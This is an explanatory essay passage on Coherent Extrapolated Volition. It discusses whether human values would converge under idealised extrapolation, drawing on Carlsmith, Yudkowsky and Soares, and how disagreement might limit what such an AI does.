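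Some disagreements would disappear with better information. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of two believers who want to worship different gods but whose wishes may become more alike if both learn that neither god exists. Yudkowsky likewise expects that people would agree more if they knew more and thought faster.

Other disagreements may survive extrapolation. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that philosophical experts' judgements about free will still vary with their personalities, even though the experts had studied the subject closely and read many of the same arguments. If temperament influences judgements about responsibility that much, it could easily influence whether someone prefers peace or adventure. Sharing human genes doesn't prevent this, because people still differ greatly in temperament.

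Carlsmith notices that the standard explanation of why an AI's values would go wrong also seems to apply to people. Soares expects the first advanced AIs to be tangled collections of mechanisms, whose final goals depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Human minds are tangled too. People with false beliefs about the world eventually run into evidence against them, but nothing similar corrects two people who resolve their inner conflicts differently. The parallel isn't exact, because humans start much closer to one another than to an AI. Carlsmith asks how close is close enough, and nobody has answered that question.

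Taken far enough, the argument defeats itself. You would have to distrust other people and even the person you will be tomorrow, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith describes this as a view to avoid rather than one Yudkowsky holds. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted paperclips, and he doubts that anyone should focus on what each person would do as absolute ruler of the universe.

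He traces much of the problem to that assumption about an absolute ruler. People have never had identical values, and laws, shared norms and limits on one another's power help them live together. One of Carlsmith's readers added that ordinary population growth brings many more people whose values differ from yours, usually without making your life worse. Differences in values become much more dangerous when one party can impose its values on everyone else.

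CEV would create an enormously powerful system, so it can't simply appeal to the balance of power, but no one person's values would control that system. If extrapolated people disagreed, the AI would do less. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want it to supply "emergency first aid" and let them make most of their own decisions. For that, it might be enough for the AI to know with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree on something, without predicting individuals in detail.

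People with very different final values could agree that they don't want to starve, be enslaved or lose their children. These wishes come from some of the most obviously evolved drives, and fulfilling them helps people pursue almost any other goal. They would probably survive several kinds of extrapolation, whichever view of human values is right. A taste for puns doesn't help people pursue other goals in this way, and eight billion people are unlikely ever to agree that there should be more puns. But the taste may survive without their agreement, because people who love puns can go on making them as long as extrapolated humanity doesn't agree to remove the taste.
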